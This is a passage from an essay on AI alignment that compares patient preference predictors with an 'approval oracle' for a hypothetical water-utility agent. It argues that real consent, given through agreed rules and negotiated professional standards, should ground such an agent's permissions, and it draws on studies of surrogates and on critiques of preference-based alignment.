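The case for relying on a prediction is much less convincing when the patient is awake. Even if a predictor gives a 99% chance that a conscious patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon must still ask. Consent is an act that changes what others are allowed to do. Until the patient agrees, the surgeon has no permission, just as a neighbour who would gladly lend you a car has not lent it to you. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point about political theories that rest on what people would agree to, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no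 contract at all, not even a weaker kind.

Asking also lets the patient refuse for no good reason, bargain, or change their mind halfway through. A forecast takes away these options even when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, connects the doctors' disagreement to two ideas of autonomy. A good predictor supports autonomy if that means decisions fit a person's own preferences, but neither a predictor nor a relative supports it if it means that the person informs themselves, weighs the options and decides.

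Most of the people a water agent deals with are awake. It could ask the resident with the dialysis machine, and a high forecast wouldn't excuse it from asking. But it can't get separate agreement from all 10,000 residents before every repair, and requiring that would stop repairs from getting done. The 0.90 forecast for the shut-off would also mean that about 1,000 of them would say no.

A better solution is to get people's actual consent to a general rule. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them if they lose the ability to decide for themselves. A town council could similarly authorise the agent to make overnight repairs with two days' notice, provided the forecast is above 0.80 and anyone with a medical need can get an exemption. The permission comes from the council's vote, and the oracle only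 checks whether a plan falls within it. The council can withdraw that permission if it dislikes the results.

People who have made such decisions seem to want this sort of arrangement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. Some also worried that others would use it to deny patients expensive care. Residents might similarly suspect a water company whose forecasts always favoured the cheapest repair.

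Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, suggests another way to keep people in charge, by having AI find the relevant passages in a patient's writings and quote them word for word. If the writings reveal what the patient wanted, the family should read them, along with the date and whether the patient was joking. If they reveal nothing, a personalised model will fall back on what people in general want while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani overlooks cases where no single passage settles the question but many small clues point the same way, which is where a predictor could add the most. But an approval oracle could both quote and predict, by giving the council the residents' letters alongside its forecast.

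### Preferences and agreed standards

The council's rule resembles an alternative to the entire project proposed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticises the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI is safe and good if it satisfies them. It argues that each AI system should instead be aligned with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI that runs a water supply would follow something like the professional standards of a good water engineer.

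*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complicated ideas, which depend on culture and circumstances, to a choice between two options.

A resident of the town may prefer that the agent repair their own street first, while believing that it should start with the hospital. A model trained on what residents ask for would learn the preference, and one trained on what they consider fair would learn the belief. Adding up preferences also treats a wish for longer showers and a need for dialysis as amounts of the same thing, but no number of long showers could outweigh an engineer's duty not to endanger patients.

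The best defense of the oracle is that approval need not mean preference. The agent can ask whether people would think it did its job properly, and people can approve of a decision that goes against their own interests. Agreed standards also have gaps. A rule that repairs must cause "no unreasonable disruption" doesn't mention festivals, so somebody has to judge whether disrupting one is unreasonable. An oracle could forecast how the people who agreed to the rule would apply it. That is a narrower question than whether they like the plan, and the company can check the answer by asking a few of them.

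This answer keeps a smaller role for the oracle. The values come from the standards and the permission comes from the agreement, while the forecast helps to apply both to cases nobody foresaw. The old problem of who gets to judge remains. If nobody invited the captives to the negotiation, the merchants at the port could agree on careful standards for a well-run auction, and an oracle could apply them without error.
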